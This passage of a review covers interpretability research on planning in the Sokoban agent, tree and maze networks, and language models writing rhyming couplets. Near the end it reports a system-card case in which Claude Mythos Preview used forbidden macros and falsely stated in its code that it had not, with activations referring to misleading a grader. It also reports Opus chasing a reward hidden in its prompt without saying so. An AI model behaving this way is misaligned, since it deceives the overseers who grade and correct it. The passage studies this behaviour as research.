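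The cut also has to include every relevant connection. When Sandmann and colleagues cut only the connection in L12H12, the correct move lost first place at layer 13 in 29.9% of cases. When they also cut the matching connection in a second head, L13H3, this rose to 44.4%. A tester who knew only about L12H12 would have missed about a third of the cases in which the choice depended on these two connections.

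## Reconstructing a planning algorithm step by step

Interventions on Leela show that its choice of move depends on information about a later move, but they don't show how the network computes that later move. In the DRC, the agent that plays Sokoban, researchers have traced much of the corresponding computation down to the weights. The DRC runs its three layers three times before each move, and each pass through the layers is called a tick.

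### Two arrows for every square

Bush and colleagues first had to guess what form a plan would take inside this agent. A push in Sokoban affects only the squares near the player, so they guessed that the agent would store its plan square by square. They defined two properties for each square:

- the direction from which the player will next step onto it
- the direction in which the player will next push a box off it

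Each property can be up, down, left, right or never. To get the correct labels, the researchers let the agent finish the level and recorded what it did.

Their simplest probe reads only the 32 numbers that one layer holds for one square, so it has 160 weights. They scored it with F1, which is 1 if the probe predicts every arrow of a given direction and no false ones, and falls towards 0 as it makes more errors. For box pushes, it scored between 0.80 and 0.93, depending on the direction and the layer. The same kind of probe on the raw board scored 0 for three directions and 0.31 for the fourth.

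That baseline is too easy to beat, because the contents of a single square give little information about where a box will go. A fairer comparison gives both probes a 3 × 3 block of squares. The probe on the raw board then scored about 0.4, while the probe on the agent's activations scored 0.92 to 0.94. The activation probe is therefore not computing the routes itself. But a linear probe can do very little planning from nine squares, so outscoring it doesn't show that the agent plans.

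Bush and colleagues also tested whether the agent instead stores a list of moves, such as "left, left, up". They trained probes on a layer's entire memory to predict the action one to ten steps ahead. These probes had 64 times as many weights as the one-square probes, yet did only slightly better than the same probes trained on the raw board. The agent's plan seems closer to directions marked on squares of the board than to a list of moves.

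### Plans that grow during the extra time

To see the plan develop, Bush and colleagues held the agent still for the first five steps of each of 1,000 levels, which gave it 15 extra ticks. Over these ticks, the decoded arrows increasingly matched the agent's later behaviour. This is consistent with an improving plan, but the match would also improve if the agent were gradually settling on a bad decision, because the researchers compared the arrows with what the agent went on to do rather than with a good solution.

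A set of hand-made levels is more informative. Each has a corridor with a box and a target at the far end, and another target in the entrance with a box beside it. Pushing the near box straight onto the near target earns a reward but blocks the corridor for good. To solve at least half of these levels, the agent needed no extra steps when the corridor was 2 squares long, one for 6 squares, two for 10 and three for 14.

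Every four additional squares thus added one step, as if something travelled along the corridor at a constant speed. The decoded arrows suggest that this was a path for the player, which grew backward from the far box to the entrance. Once the path reached the entrance, the plan for the near box changed.

The researchers then imitated the arrival of this path in 200 similar levels that the agent could not solve without extra time. They added the probe's vector for "the player will step here" to the agent's memory at the corridor entrance. This worked very well in the second layer, with the agent pushing the near box out of the way and solving the level. The researchers had not edited the arrow on the box itself, so a representation of a later step changed an earlier push, which is clear evidence of look-ahead.

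### Making the agent take the long way round

In the main intervention experiment, Bush and colleagues tried to make the agent perform worse by steering it onto longer routes. They built 200 levels in which the player could reach the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 in which the player could push one box to its target by a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent always took the shorter route. At every step, the researchers added the vector for "never" to the squares of the short route. They also added a direction vector to the first square of the long route until the agent had moved in that direction.

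With edits to the third layer, the agent solved the level by the longer player path in 98.8% of cases and by the longer box route in 80.6%. With random vectors of similar length, the rates were 27.8% and 4.1%. The 27.8% figure is unreliable because its standard deviation across five sets of random vectors was 38 percentage points, but the gap is still large. Box edits in the first layer had a weaker effect, with a success rate of 56.2% compared with 31.5% for random vectors.

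Without the "never" vectors, the edit's success rate fell sharply for player paths and less for box routes. The edit therefore acts partly like a wall across the short path, after which the agent finds the other way. This is still evidence that the arrows control behaviour, because the edit changes only the agent's memory.

### Reading the plan without a probe

None of this shows how the arrows get onto the map. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, looked for the mechanism in the agent whose pacing some of them had studied earlier. Each layer's memory consists of 32 channels, and a channel is a map with one number for every square. The researchers inspected all 96 channels by eye and sorted them by what they seemed to represent:

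| Type of channel | Number | What it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | Future pushes in one direction |
| Player movement | 10 | Future steps in one direction |
| Combined path | 29 | Future movements in several directions |
| Next action | 8 | The next move, collected for the output |
| Objects | 8 | Mostly targets, sometimes boxes or the player |
| Unlabelled | 21 | No pattern that the researchers could name |

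The first three groups are the path channels. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high value on a square means the agent will push a box on that square to the right. Short-term path channels cover roughly the next ten steps, and long-term ones cover steps 10 to 50. When two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, the long-term channel holds the later push until the first is over, and then the value moves to the short-term channel.

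To check the labels, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what a group of channels had carried over from the previous step, but let the channels recompute their values from the board. The agent solved 57.6% fewer medium-difficulty levels when they did this to the 59 path channels, but only 10.5% fewer when they did it to the other 37 channels. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still caused a drop of 41.3%, so the difference isn't only due to there being more path channels.

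Editing the path channels also controlled the agent better than using probes did. Edits to the box channels succeeded in making the agent take a different action 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% for a box probe. For the player's movements, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the difference to probes learning to give weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan.

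### How a route grows, stops and retreats

Each channel receives values from the surrounding squares through kernels, which are 3 × 3 grids of weights. A kernel is the same at every square and in every level, so an explanation in terms of kernels can cover all inputs, whereas a feature circuit applies to only one input.

The first kernels to act detect the objects on the board and place small positive values in the path channels next to boxes and targets. These values start a route at each end. Other kernels then extend the routes forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In the "right" channel, for example, a kernel copies a value one square to the right to extend a route forward, or one square to the left to extend it backward. Weaker kernels link the channels for different directions, which allows a route to turn. Because these kernels are weaker, the route tends to go straight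 until something stops it.

Walls, targets and other objects contribute negative values that stop a route from growing through them. The same kernels that extend a route also carry these negative values back along it. A route that runs into a wall therefore weakens from its far end backward until an alternative can take over at an earlier square. Taufeeque and colleagues call this a form of backtracking.

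Finally, the short-term channels for different directions suppress one another on the same square, so usually only the strongest stays active. In a level with two equally good routes, both appeared at first, and the slightly stronger one soon eliminated the other. When the researchers set the weights between the "down" and "right" channels to zero, both routes stayed active.

### A worked example with one dead end

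A small invented example shows these parts working together. It leaves out the player and uses a much simpler update than the real network. The box starts on A and has to reach F:

| A (box) | B | wall |
|---|---|---|
| C | wall | wall |
| D | E | F (target) |

The correct route goes down from A through C to D, then right through E to F. A push to the right from A leads only to B, where the corridor ends. The example tracks the pushes on these two routes and updates them all together at each tick:

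1. **Start.** The box gives A a value of 0.6 for "right" and 0.5 for "down". The target gives E a value of 0.6 for "right", because a push to the right from E reaches it.
2. **Extend.** Each push takes the largest of its starting value, 0.8 times a positive neighbouring value in the same direction, and 0.5 times a positive neighbouring value round a corner. Neighbours count only if they are on the same route, either before or after the push.
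3. **Retreat.** One tick after a route reaches a wall, the wall square takes the value −1 and keeps it. If the next square on a route has a negative value, the push adds 0.8 times that value to the result of the second rule.
4. **Compete.** If two pushes on a square are both positive, the smaller becomes 0.

| Tick | A right | B right | Wall after B | A down | C down | D right | E right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
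| Start | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.48 | −1 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.60 | −0.32 | −1 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.32 | −1 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0 | −0.80 | −1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| 6 | −0.04 | −0.80 | −1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.60 |

At the start, "right" scores 0.6 on A and "down" scores 0.5. At tick 1, the wrong route grows to B, while the other route grows backward from the target to D. At tick 2, the wrong route hits the wall, and the backward route turns the corner to C.

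At tick 3, the wall's negative value reaches B, and the push to the right there becomes 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.32. At tick 4, this lowers "right" on A to 0.6 − 0.8 × 0.32 = 0.34, which is less than the 0.5 for "down", so "down" survives the competition. All four pushes on the correct route are now positive, which completes the plan. By tick 6, "right" on A is below zero and would be eliminated even without competition.

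If the wall never became negative, "right" on A would stay at 0.6 and the box would go into the dead end. Taufeeque and colleagues tested something similar on the real network, using a 20 × 20 level where a route growing backward from the target ran into a wall. When they made the negative values near the wall positive, the network kept the bad route, which then went straight through the wall.

They repeated this on 512 levels, choosing moments when a planned push had suddenly lost more than half its value next to a negative square. Making the negative square positive prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels but only 48.9% in the short-term ones. They attribute the lower figure to negative values having other uses in the short-term channels, such as in the competition between directions. That is plausible, but the evidence for backtracking is still much stronger for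 distant pushes than for imminent ones.

### How much of the agent remains unexplained

Of the agent's 96 channels, 21 (22%) have no label. This count understates how much is unexplained, because a label doesn't account for everything a channel does. Taufeeque and colleagues tried to predict each channel's values from the objects on the board and the agent's future movements. For the box channels, the correlation between predicted and actual values averaged 0.66, compared with 0.21 when they used the objects alone. A correlation of 0.66 leaves more than half of the variation unexplained, but they regard it as a lower bound because their simple model ignores gradual changes and rejected routes.

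The published diagrams of the kernels are averages, and most individual kernels don't match the ideal pattern exactly. The account also largely leaves out one part of the memory, the cell state, even though replacing it with its average at the start of each step lowered the agent's success by 21%.

The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, works on another and then returns to the first, which saves steps. Taufeeque and colleagues don't know how it decides when to switch. They also can't explain why moving the player by one square, or slightly changing an obstacle, sometimes changes the chosen plan.

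Even so, the researchers used the explanation to predict how to repair a failure. The agent had trained only on small boards, and on large ones the values in the path channels faded before the two ends of a route could meet. The researchers multiplied the weights that maintain the memory by 1.2, which raised the largest zigzag levels the agent could solve from 15 × 15 squares to 25 × 25. Larger multipliers could make the values chaotic. They also trained four more agents from different random starting weights and found path channels and extension kernels in all four, and competition between directions in most.

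### Climbing a tree one layer at a time

Researchers can explain more of a network's computation when its task is simpler. Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, trained a six-layer transformer to find paths in trees with 16 nodes. The network receives the root, a list of the tree's edges and a goal at the tip of one branch. It produces the path from the root to the goal, one node at a time. It found the complete path in 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

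Suppose the path is 1, 2, 4, 9, with 1 as the root and 9 as the goal. To choose between the branches at node 1, the network has to find out which of them leads to 9. It does this by working backward within a single forward pass:

1. In the first layer, each edge's record of its lower node also receives the name of the upper node. The last position in the text receives the goal, 9.
2. In the second layer, an attention head looks up 9 and copies its parent, 4, to the last position.
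3. In the third layer, another head looks up 4 and copies its parent, 2.
4. The node above 2 is the current node, 1, so the network outputs 2.

Each layer after the first can climb one edge, so the six-layer network can climb up to five. Brinkmann and colleagues tested this account with causal scrubbing, a strict form of activation patching. If a head only writes the node two edges above the goal, its output should be interchangeable between any two trees with the same node in that position. When the researchers swapped head outputs between such trees, the network kept nearly all of its performance on paths of up to five edges.

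For longer paths, the network starts climbing from several nodes at once. It stores the resulting pieces of path at positions in the text, such as commas, that it no longer needs for anything else, and later joins the pieces that overlap. For example, if one piece runs from 9 up to 4 and another from 4 up to 1, joining them gives the path from 9 to 1. When the researchers replaced the stored pieces with those from other trees, the predictions did not change for paths of up to four edges and hardly changed for five, but became clearly worse for longer paths.

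The network also has a cruder method for when the pieces don't connect. It favours children of the current node that have children themselves, because a node without children can't lead to a distant goal. The heads in the last two layers therefore do more than climb the tree, and causal scrubbing on longer paths made the network assign high probability to wrong answers. The analysis covers only edge lists ordered from the leaves of the tree to the root, although preliminary checks on other orders suggested similar mechanisms.

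The limit of one edge per layer applies because the network has to finish its climb before it outputs the next node. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) shows that a one-layer transformer can solve a similar task if it writes out the climb one node at a time. Each step then gets its own forward pass, but writing out the steps is no longer internal planning.

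### Filling in dead ends

The recurrent maze network mentioned earlier uses an even simpler method, which is to fill in dead ends. It receives a picture of a maze and has to colour the path between two marked squares white. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, a post by Adrià Garriga-Alonso, describes a network of this kind trained on 9 × 9 mazes. Garriga-Alonso, who later helped reverse-engineer the Sokoban agent, ran the network on a 33 × 33 maze and plotted its output after each of 40 iterations.

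In the plot, negative values appear at the dead ends and positive ones at the two marked squares, and both spread along the corridors. At a junction, the spreading pauses until all but one of the branches have a value. The junction then becomes positive if any of those values is positive, and negative otherwise. Once every dead-end corridor is negative, only the path between the marked squares remains.

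A description based on one picture could easily be wrong. *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues, 2024) implemented dead-end filling as an ordinary program and compared its output with that of a network of the same design on 143,000 mazes. The two agreed on 98.8% of them, including mazes with loops. Dead-end filling fails on those mazes because a loop contains no dead end, and the network failed in the same way, leaving the whole loop in its answer.

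But Knutson and colleagues also found a case where the network and the algorithm behave differently. In the training mazes, the starting square was always at a dead end. When the start could be anywhere, the network's success on 9 × 9 mazes fell from 100% to 72%, although dead-end filling would still have worked. So a description that was almost perfect on one large family of mazes was wrong after a seemingly trivial change. They conclude that the network has only approximately learned the algorithm. Nobody has compared the Sokoban agent in this way with a program built from its description, which would be a good test of how complete the description is.

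### Which of the three networks search

Unlike look-ahead, search requires comparing several possible futures. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues define it similarly in *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, their slides on the Sokoban work.

| Network | Look-ahead | Search |
|---|---|---|
| Sokoban agent | Yes | Yes, but the comparison is local |
| Tree transformer | Yes | No, except perhaps in joining pieces |
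| Maze network | Doubtful | No, it eliminates squares |

The Sokoban agent has the best claim to be searching. It represents several routes at the same time, and they compete to determine the next push. But it doesn't score each complete route and choose the best. In the worked example, "right" lost on A because negative values had weakened it, and the network never compared the two routes as wholes. The agent also seems to stop searching once it has a complete route. Bush and colleagues removed a wall during play to open a shorter route for a box, and in two of their five published examples the agent kept its old plan.

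This still satisfies the three conditions that Bush and colleagues set for planning. The agent forms sequences of future pushes, and these plans control what it does. It also evaluates routes by their consequences in a simple way, by rejecting those that would run into a wall. The kernels encode the necessary knowledge of where a push moves a box and which squares the box can't enter.

The tree transformer looks ahead, because it represents later nodes on the path and uses them to choose the next one. But every node in a tree has only one parent, so the network can trace the path back from the goal without comparing alternatives. When it joins pieces of the path, it has several candidates and keeps the one that fits, which is closer to matching than to ranking.

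The maze network is harder to classify. It colours the whole path at once, so there is no current move that a future move could influence. It also finds a correct path without representing any particular route as an option. Garriga-Alonso still calls it "technically a learned optimizer" because it can connect any two squares, but adds that its range of goals is too narrow to reveal much about more capable systems.

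### Whether anyone could exchange the objective

All three networks can be given a new destination. Changing the goal in the prompt sends the tree transformer to another branch, and moving a target on the board changes the Sokoban agent's plan. This makes their objectives exchangeable only in a weak sense. A satellite navigation system also accepts any address, but it can't be told to prefer scenic roads unless somebody has built in that option. A learned optimizer in the sense of Hubinger and colleagues would need an explicit objective, and the interesting change would be replacing the standard it uses to judge its options.

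Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the Sokoban agent is a learned optimizer. In their view, the path channels work somewhat like a value function, which estimates how good each action is. Targets supply positive values, obstacles supply negative ones, and the competition selects the higher value. They also point out that these values do not measure the length of a route, so they differ from the reward used in training, which penalized every step.

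They demonstrated this in a level where one route to the target was 13 squares long and the other 7. Normally, the agent chooses the shorter route, because routes grow at a limited speed and the shorter one connects first. They wrote both routes into the agent's memory, each with only two squares missing. The agent chose the longer route, because its final stretch reached the target with a higher value. When they left three squares missing from the longer route and two from the shorter, the agent chose the shorter one.

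This is good evidence that the preference for short routes comes from the speed of the process. It also weakens the claim that the agent has an explicit objective. No part of the agent penalizes length, so one couldn't make it prefer long routes by finding and reversing a stored standard. One would have to change how routes grow. The values that supposedly score the plan are also the plan itself, so no separate component scores routes. In the slides, the researchers more cautiously call what they found "sort of a value function".

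A partial exchange might still be possible. The kernels that start the backward routes respond to the colour of the targets. If researchers changed these kernels to respond to some other object, the agent might plan routes to that object without other changes to the network. That would show that what the agent plans towards is separable from how it plans, which giving it a new destination does not show. The change would not give the agent a different way of judging routes, such as preferring those that keep boxes away from walls.

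## Finding a planned word in a language model

Researchers who studied chess, maze and Sokoban networks knew roughly what a plan would have to contain, because a chess puzzle has a winning sequence of moves and a Sokoban box has to end up on a target. A language model, by contrast, could follow the first line of a couplet with thousands of acceptable second lines, so there is no best line to look for in its activations. The only record of what it might have planned is the text it goes on to write, and it may have written that text without a plan.

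A language model also produces one token at a time, with a separate forward pass for each. Each token becomes part of the next input, so the model's later inputs consist largely of its own words. A plan can still persist across passes, because attention at later positions can use activations from earlier ones. If the model chose a rhyme at the end of the first line, it could store the word in the activations at that position and use it throughout the second line.

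### Reading later words from one activation

In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) tested how much a single activation vector in GPT-J-6B, an open-weight language model, reveals about later words. Given "Madison Square Garden is located in", the model continues with "New York City". The researchers took the activation vector at "in", inserted it into an unrelated prompt, and checked whether the model still produced the same continuation. This worked best when the unrelated prompt was a sequence of vectors trained for the purpose. With these trained prompts, they recovered the token after next in more than 48% of cases, compared with 20.1% for a bigram model, which predicts each token from the one before it.

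The test was easier than it sounds because Pal and colleagues used only places where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, and they supplied that token when decoding the one after it. "New" was therefore already in the input when the model had to produce "York". Accuracy also rose with GPT-J's confidence in its next token, from 26% when confidence was below 30% to 95% when it was above 90%. We would expect this if much of the success came from names and stock phrases. A representation of New York at "in" helps predict both "New" and "York", whether or not the model has prepared the second word.

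### Prepared for later, or a by-product

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, named the two possibilities. In pre-caching, the model computes features that don't help predict the next token but will help predict a later one. In breadcrumbs, the features that best predict the next token also happen to be useful later.

They separated the two by changing how a model learns. Normally, an error in predicting one token also adjusts the computation at all the positions before it. If ℓⱼ is the error at position j and θᵢ stands for the weights as used at position i, then

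ordinary update: sum of ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ over all i ≤ j

myopic update: sum of ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ over i = j only

A myopic model can still read activations at earlier positions, but its training never rewards it for storing information there for later use. Its extra error, which Wu and colleagues call the myopia gap, therefore measures pre-caching.

They first tried this on an artificial task in which the model sometimes had to add up ten values, each a complicated function of one of the last ten inputs. Calculating each value when its input arrives is much easier than calculating all ten at the end. When the sum was needed 30% of the time, the ordinary model's error was 0.003 and the myopic model's was 1.03, not much better than the 1.26 for always answering zero. Transformers can therefore learn to prepare intermediate results when the task requires it.

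On ordinary text, the difference was much smaller. A 124-million-parameter GPT-2 had an average error of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that could not read earlier positions had an average error of 5.33. The gap of 0.12 means the myopic model typically gave the correct token about 11% less probability. In a second set of models, with up to 2.8 billion parameters, the gap grew with size. Wu and colleagues conclude that breadcrumbs explain most of what small models do, and that pre-caching matters more in larger ones.

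*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) supports the breadcrumbs explanation for Google's open-weight Gemma 2 models. Linear maps trained to predict tokens up to five places further ahead relied more on features that help with the next token than on features that arise from pre-caching.

But these experiments don't settle whether language models plan. The ordinary model in the artificial task prepared values for a sum without representing any future output. A model can also plan without pre-caching, because a planned word can help with the next one, as in the earlier example of choosing "an" before "accountant". Even myopic training would reward this. The myopia gap is an average over all kinds of text, so planning that occurs only in the occasional poem would hardly affect it.

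### Predicting the whole response from the prompt

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, looked much further ahead. They trained small neural networks as probes on a model's activations at the prompt, before it had written anything. The probes predicted six properties of the coming response:

- its length
- the number of steps in a mathematical solution
- which animal would appear in a story
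- which multiple-choice answer the model would give after explaining its reasons
- whether its answer to a difficult question would be correct
- whether it would correctly agree or disagree with a factual statement

The probes did better than random guessing on all the classification tasks, and their predictions of length and number of steps correlated with the actual values. They also worked, though less well, on prompts from a different dataset. Dong and colleagues conclude that models plan at least part of their response as soon as they have read the prompt.

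Random guessing is a weak baseline here, because the prompt contains much of the information needed to predict the response. Someone who knew nothing about the model's plans could predict from the prompt alone that a hard mathematical problem will need more steps, or that an obscure medical question is more likely to get a wrong answer. A useful comparison would be a probe trained on a different model's activations for the same prompts. If that probe predicted the first model's responses equally well, the information would come from the prompt.

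Dong and colleagues also applied two of the probes at later points in the response. Accuracy was high at first, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end. They suggest that the model outlines its response, concentrates on local wording, and then returns to the plan. But they had trained the probes on the prompt, so the dip may only mean that the model encodes the information differently while writing. They acknowledge that they have not shown whether these representations influence the response.

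*Where's the Plan?* (2026) sets a stricter standard for rhyme planning. A location in the network counts as a causally active planning site only if replacing its activation with one from a run that leads to a different rhyme shifts the output towards that rhyme.

### The rabbit at the line break

Researchers at Anthropic ran the best-known experiment of this kind on one of the company's own models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024 (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*). They asked it to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Haiku wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

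Lindsey and colleagues built a feature circuit for the word "rabbit", using a transcoder with 30 million features, and found that important parts of the circuit were active at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. They had expected Haiku to improvise, writing a sensible line word by word and choosing a rhyme only at the end. Instead, features for the sound of "it" activated features for words that rhyme with "grab it", including "rabbit" and "habit", which in turn promoted "rabbit" at the end of the line.

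The researchers then edited the features in Haiku itself. When they suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, the new line ended in "a powerful habit". In another test, they suppressed both candidates and added a "green" feature found in a different poem. They tried this edit at each token, and it changed the final word only at the line break. Haiku therefore seems to store the candidates at the line break, where it can retrieve them when processing later tokens.

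This is forward planning. To test for backward planning, Lindsey and colleagues built a second circuit, for the word "like" in the middle of the line. The "rabbit" features were active there too, and they promoted features for making comparisons, which led to "like a". Suppressing the "rabbit" features removed the comparison as well as the final word, because the line now ended in "habit", and a hunger can be called a habit without a comparison.

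To test whether this worked beyond one couplet, they added the "rabbit" or "green" feature at the line break in 25 randomly chosen poems. Haiku ended its line with the matching word in 70% of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", for example, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green" instead of a line ending in "night".

### What kind of plan it is

The 70% is evidence that these features strongly influence how a line ends, but not that Haiku normally plans 70% of its lines. "Green" doesn't rhyme with "light", so the edit overrode the rhyme that a plan for a couplet is supposed to produce. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. They point out that their transcoder may lack features for the other words, or that Haiku may not always plan.

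The features may also represent something broader than a word. Lindsey and colleagues count a line ending in "a timid hare" as a success for "rabbit". If the feature represents the animal, adding it could change the topic of the whole line, and wording suited to rabbits would follow without the model planning a particular last word. The change from "like a starving" to "a powerful" is harder to explain this way, because the new wording fits the grammar of the new ending. A stricter test would check whether the altered wording makes the new final word more likely than the original wording does.

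Even if Haiku is working towards a word, its plan is quite simple. Nobody has shown that its activations at the line break also represent the words leading to that word. Lindsey and colleagues stress that Haiku considers more than one candidate, which is a step towards search. But search would require Haiku to compare the candidates by what would follow from each, for instance by how good a line it could build. The experiment is good evidence for look-ahead, but it doesn't show whether Haiku makes this comparison. Haiku might choose "rabbit" simply because the first line mentions a carrot.

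Lindsey and colleagues found one other example of working backward, in Haiku's written reasoning. Haiku started from the answer it was going to give and made up an intermediate result that would lead to it. This suggests that backward planning isn't limited to rhymes.

### How much of the model the method covers

The circuits describe a stand-in for Haiku that is built from the transcoder's features and takes Haiku's attention patterns as given. For each prompt, the researchers add the difference between the stand-in's activations and Haiku's as "error nodes", which influence the rest of the circuit but have no interpretation.

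This is why the edits to Haiku itself are important, but the editing technique guarantees some of the agreement with the circuit because it holds activations in the earlier layers at the edited values. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give the most weight to changes in Haiku's output.

The researchers report that their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then, it revealed only a small fraction of what the model was doing, and the published examples are all successes. The couplet therefore shows that such planning can happen, but not how common it is. The researchers warn that their method could easily miss a computation that matters for safety, so finding nothing would be only slightly reassuring.

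### Planning and improvising in code

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, turned the idea into a procedure that they could apply to many prompts. Their test looks for a feature that is active before the model produces its next token and has two properties:

1. The feature promotes a specific token that the model will produce later.
2. Suppressing the feature changes the next token and at least one token in between, and the later token no longer appears.

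The paper calls it improvisation if the feature affects the later token only just before the model produces that token. It excludes unclear cases, such as when the later token is already in the prompt or when suppressing the feature turns the output into nonsense.

They gave the carrot couplet to Gemma-2-2B, a model with about two billion parameters. It wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", and no feature passed the test. Features for sounds and for compulsion, as in "had to grab", combined to produce "habit" at the very end. Haiku and Gemma therefore seem to complete the couplet in different ways, although the researchers' tools could have missed a relevant feature. Wider tests have produced mixed results. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports implicit planning in 23 open-weight models, while Hanna and Ameisen found little backward planning for rhymes in the Qwen-3 family.

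Nainani and colleagues then examined 60 short programming tasks that the instruction-tuned version of Gemma solves. They found planning in 13 and improvisation in 11, and the other 36 were unclear. In one task, the program has to sort pairs by their second element, which has index 1 in Python. After writing the name of the list, Gemma produces a comma, which allows it to add a sorting rule that ends in "1". When the researchers suppressed the feature for "1", Gemma closed the bracket instead, and the program failed.

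This is a good example of a later token influencing an earlier one, but another of the researchers' examples shows a problem with the test. The task is to calculate a tetrahedral number with the formula n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6. The researchers trace the plan to write the "2" back to the word "find" in the instructions, "Write a function to find…". A language model's activations at "find" can't depend on the words that come after it, so a feature there can't contain a plan for this formula. Suppressing the feature still changed the program, perhaps by disturbing how the model processed the rest of the task, and this counted as planning under the test.

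The base version of Gemma, before instruction tuning, solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only seven of the 13 planning tasks. If its six failures were distributed at random among the 24 tasks, the chance that all six would be planning tasks is about 1%. But the planning tasks may just be harder. In the tetrahedral task, the base model had features for both "2" and a minus sign that leads to a wrong formula. Suppressing the minus-sign feature made the model write the correct formula. Nainani and colleagues infer that instruction tuning helps the model choose better between plans that the base model already forms.

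### The same couplet in a 2026 model

Anthropic researchers later repeated the couplet experiment on a much more capable model, Claude Opus 4.6, with a new technique. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how they trained one language model to describe an activation vector in words and a second to reconstruct the vector from the description. They gave descriptions a higher reward when the reconstruction was closer to the original vector. The versions they tested recovered 60–80% of the variation in the activations.

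At the line break after "grab it", the description mentioned a rabbit several times and the word "habit". It also mentioned a header, "Foolish poetry!", that was not in the prompt. Such inventions are common, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise paying attention to recurring themes and checking them by other means. To check the rabbit theme, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. They then converted the original and edited descriptions back into vectors and added the difference to Opus's activations at the line break. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, as in "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

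The steering worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd. The researchers note that the steering may have promoted the word "mouse" in general, since that word was in the edited description. The example line keeps the original comparison and changes only its last two words, so it is weaker evidence of backward planning than Haiku's switch to "a powerful habit". Without steering, Opus wrote exactly the same second line as Haiku, a line Anthropic had published in March 2025. Opus may have remembered it from training, so a new couplet would have been a better test.

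The same work also found evidence that a model can prepare information well before using it. In one test, the researchers told Opus to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. Opus reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. Both the descriptions and a feature circuit indicated that it had worked out the answer while reading the question and later relied on that answer more than on the tool's. This resembles pre-caching, but Opus had prepared an answer, not a sequence of future actions.

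A case in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports the company's tests of the model, comes closer to planning. The task forbade macros, a kind of programming shortcut, but the model used one and added a line to its program stating that it had not. The descriptions of the model's activations referred to misleading a grader, although the model had written nothing about doing so.

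Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested a simpler version of this on Opus. They asked it for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers. Opus almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. They then edited the description at the end of the formula so that even numbers brought a penalty, and steered with the difference. This made Opus give odd numbers more often than steering with a random vector did.

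This result is harder to explain as the edit promoting a word, because the edit changed only what would happen after an even answer. Opus's choice therefore seems to depend on its representation of a consequence, which the rhyme experiments didn't show. But the experiment involves a single choice, the prompt states the reward, and the researchers found that small changes to the prompt could alter Opus's behaviour.

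## Why tests of the same language models disagree

Three studies from 2026 tested how Qwen-3-14B, an open-weight model with 14 billion parameters, writes rhyming couplets, and reached different conclusions. Maar, Paperno and colleagues, in *What's the plan?*, include it among 23 models that plan implicitly, and call this a universal mechanism. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that it plans forward but hardly backward in couplets. Ma and Rui, in *Where's the Plan?*, find that it does not store its rhyme at the line break, unlike Claude 3.5 Haiku, which seemed to.

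The three groups' measurements conflict much less than their conclusions. The groups edited different activations, and they disagreed about what evidence of planning the words before the rhyme must provide.

### Two places to intervene

All three groups edited activations around the end of the first line and then let the model write the second. They could edit at either of two tokens, the last word or the line break after it. The last word sets the rhyme, so the model has to use it to rhyme at all. The line break has no sound of its own, so if the activations there contain a rhyme, the network must have moved it there.

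Maar and colleagues used steering. They collected 105 first lines for each of ten rhyme families, such as words that rhyme with "light". For a pair of families, they averaged the activations at one token over 85 lines from each, and calculated

steering vector = 1.5 × (average for new rhyme − average for old rhyme)

They added this vector at the same token in the 20 remaining lines and sampled a second line 50 times for each. Steering at the last word worked in all 23 models, which had between 1 and 32 billion parameters. Except in the models that were worst at rhyming, the new rhyme appeared about as often as the old one had without steering. Steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-27B.

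Ma and Rui used activation patching on 14 models with up to 70 billion parameters. They wrote pairs of first lines with different last words, such as "fright" and "fear", and copied activations from one run into the other. The table gives the share of second lines that switched to the other rhyme when they patched every layer at once:

| Model | Last word patched | Line break patched |
|---|---|---|
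| Qwen-3-14B | 63% | 7% |
| Qwen-3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

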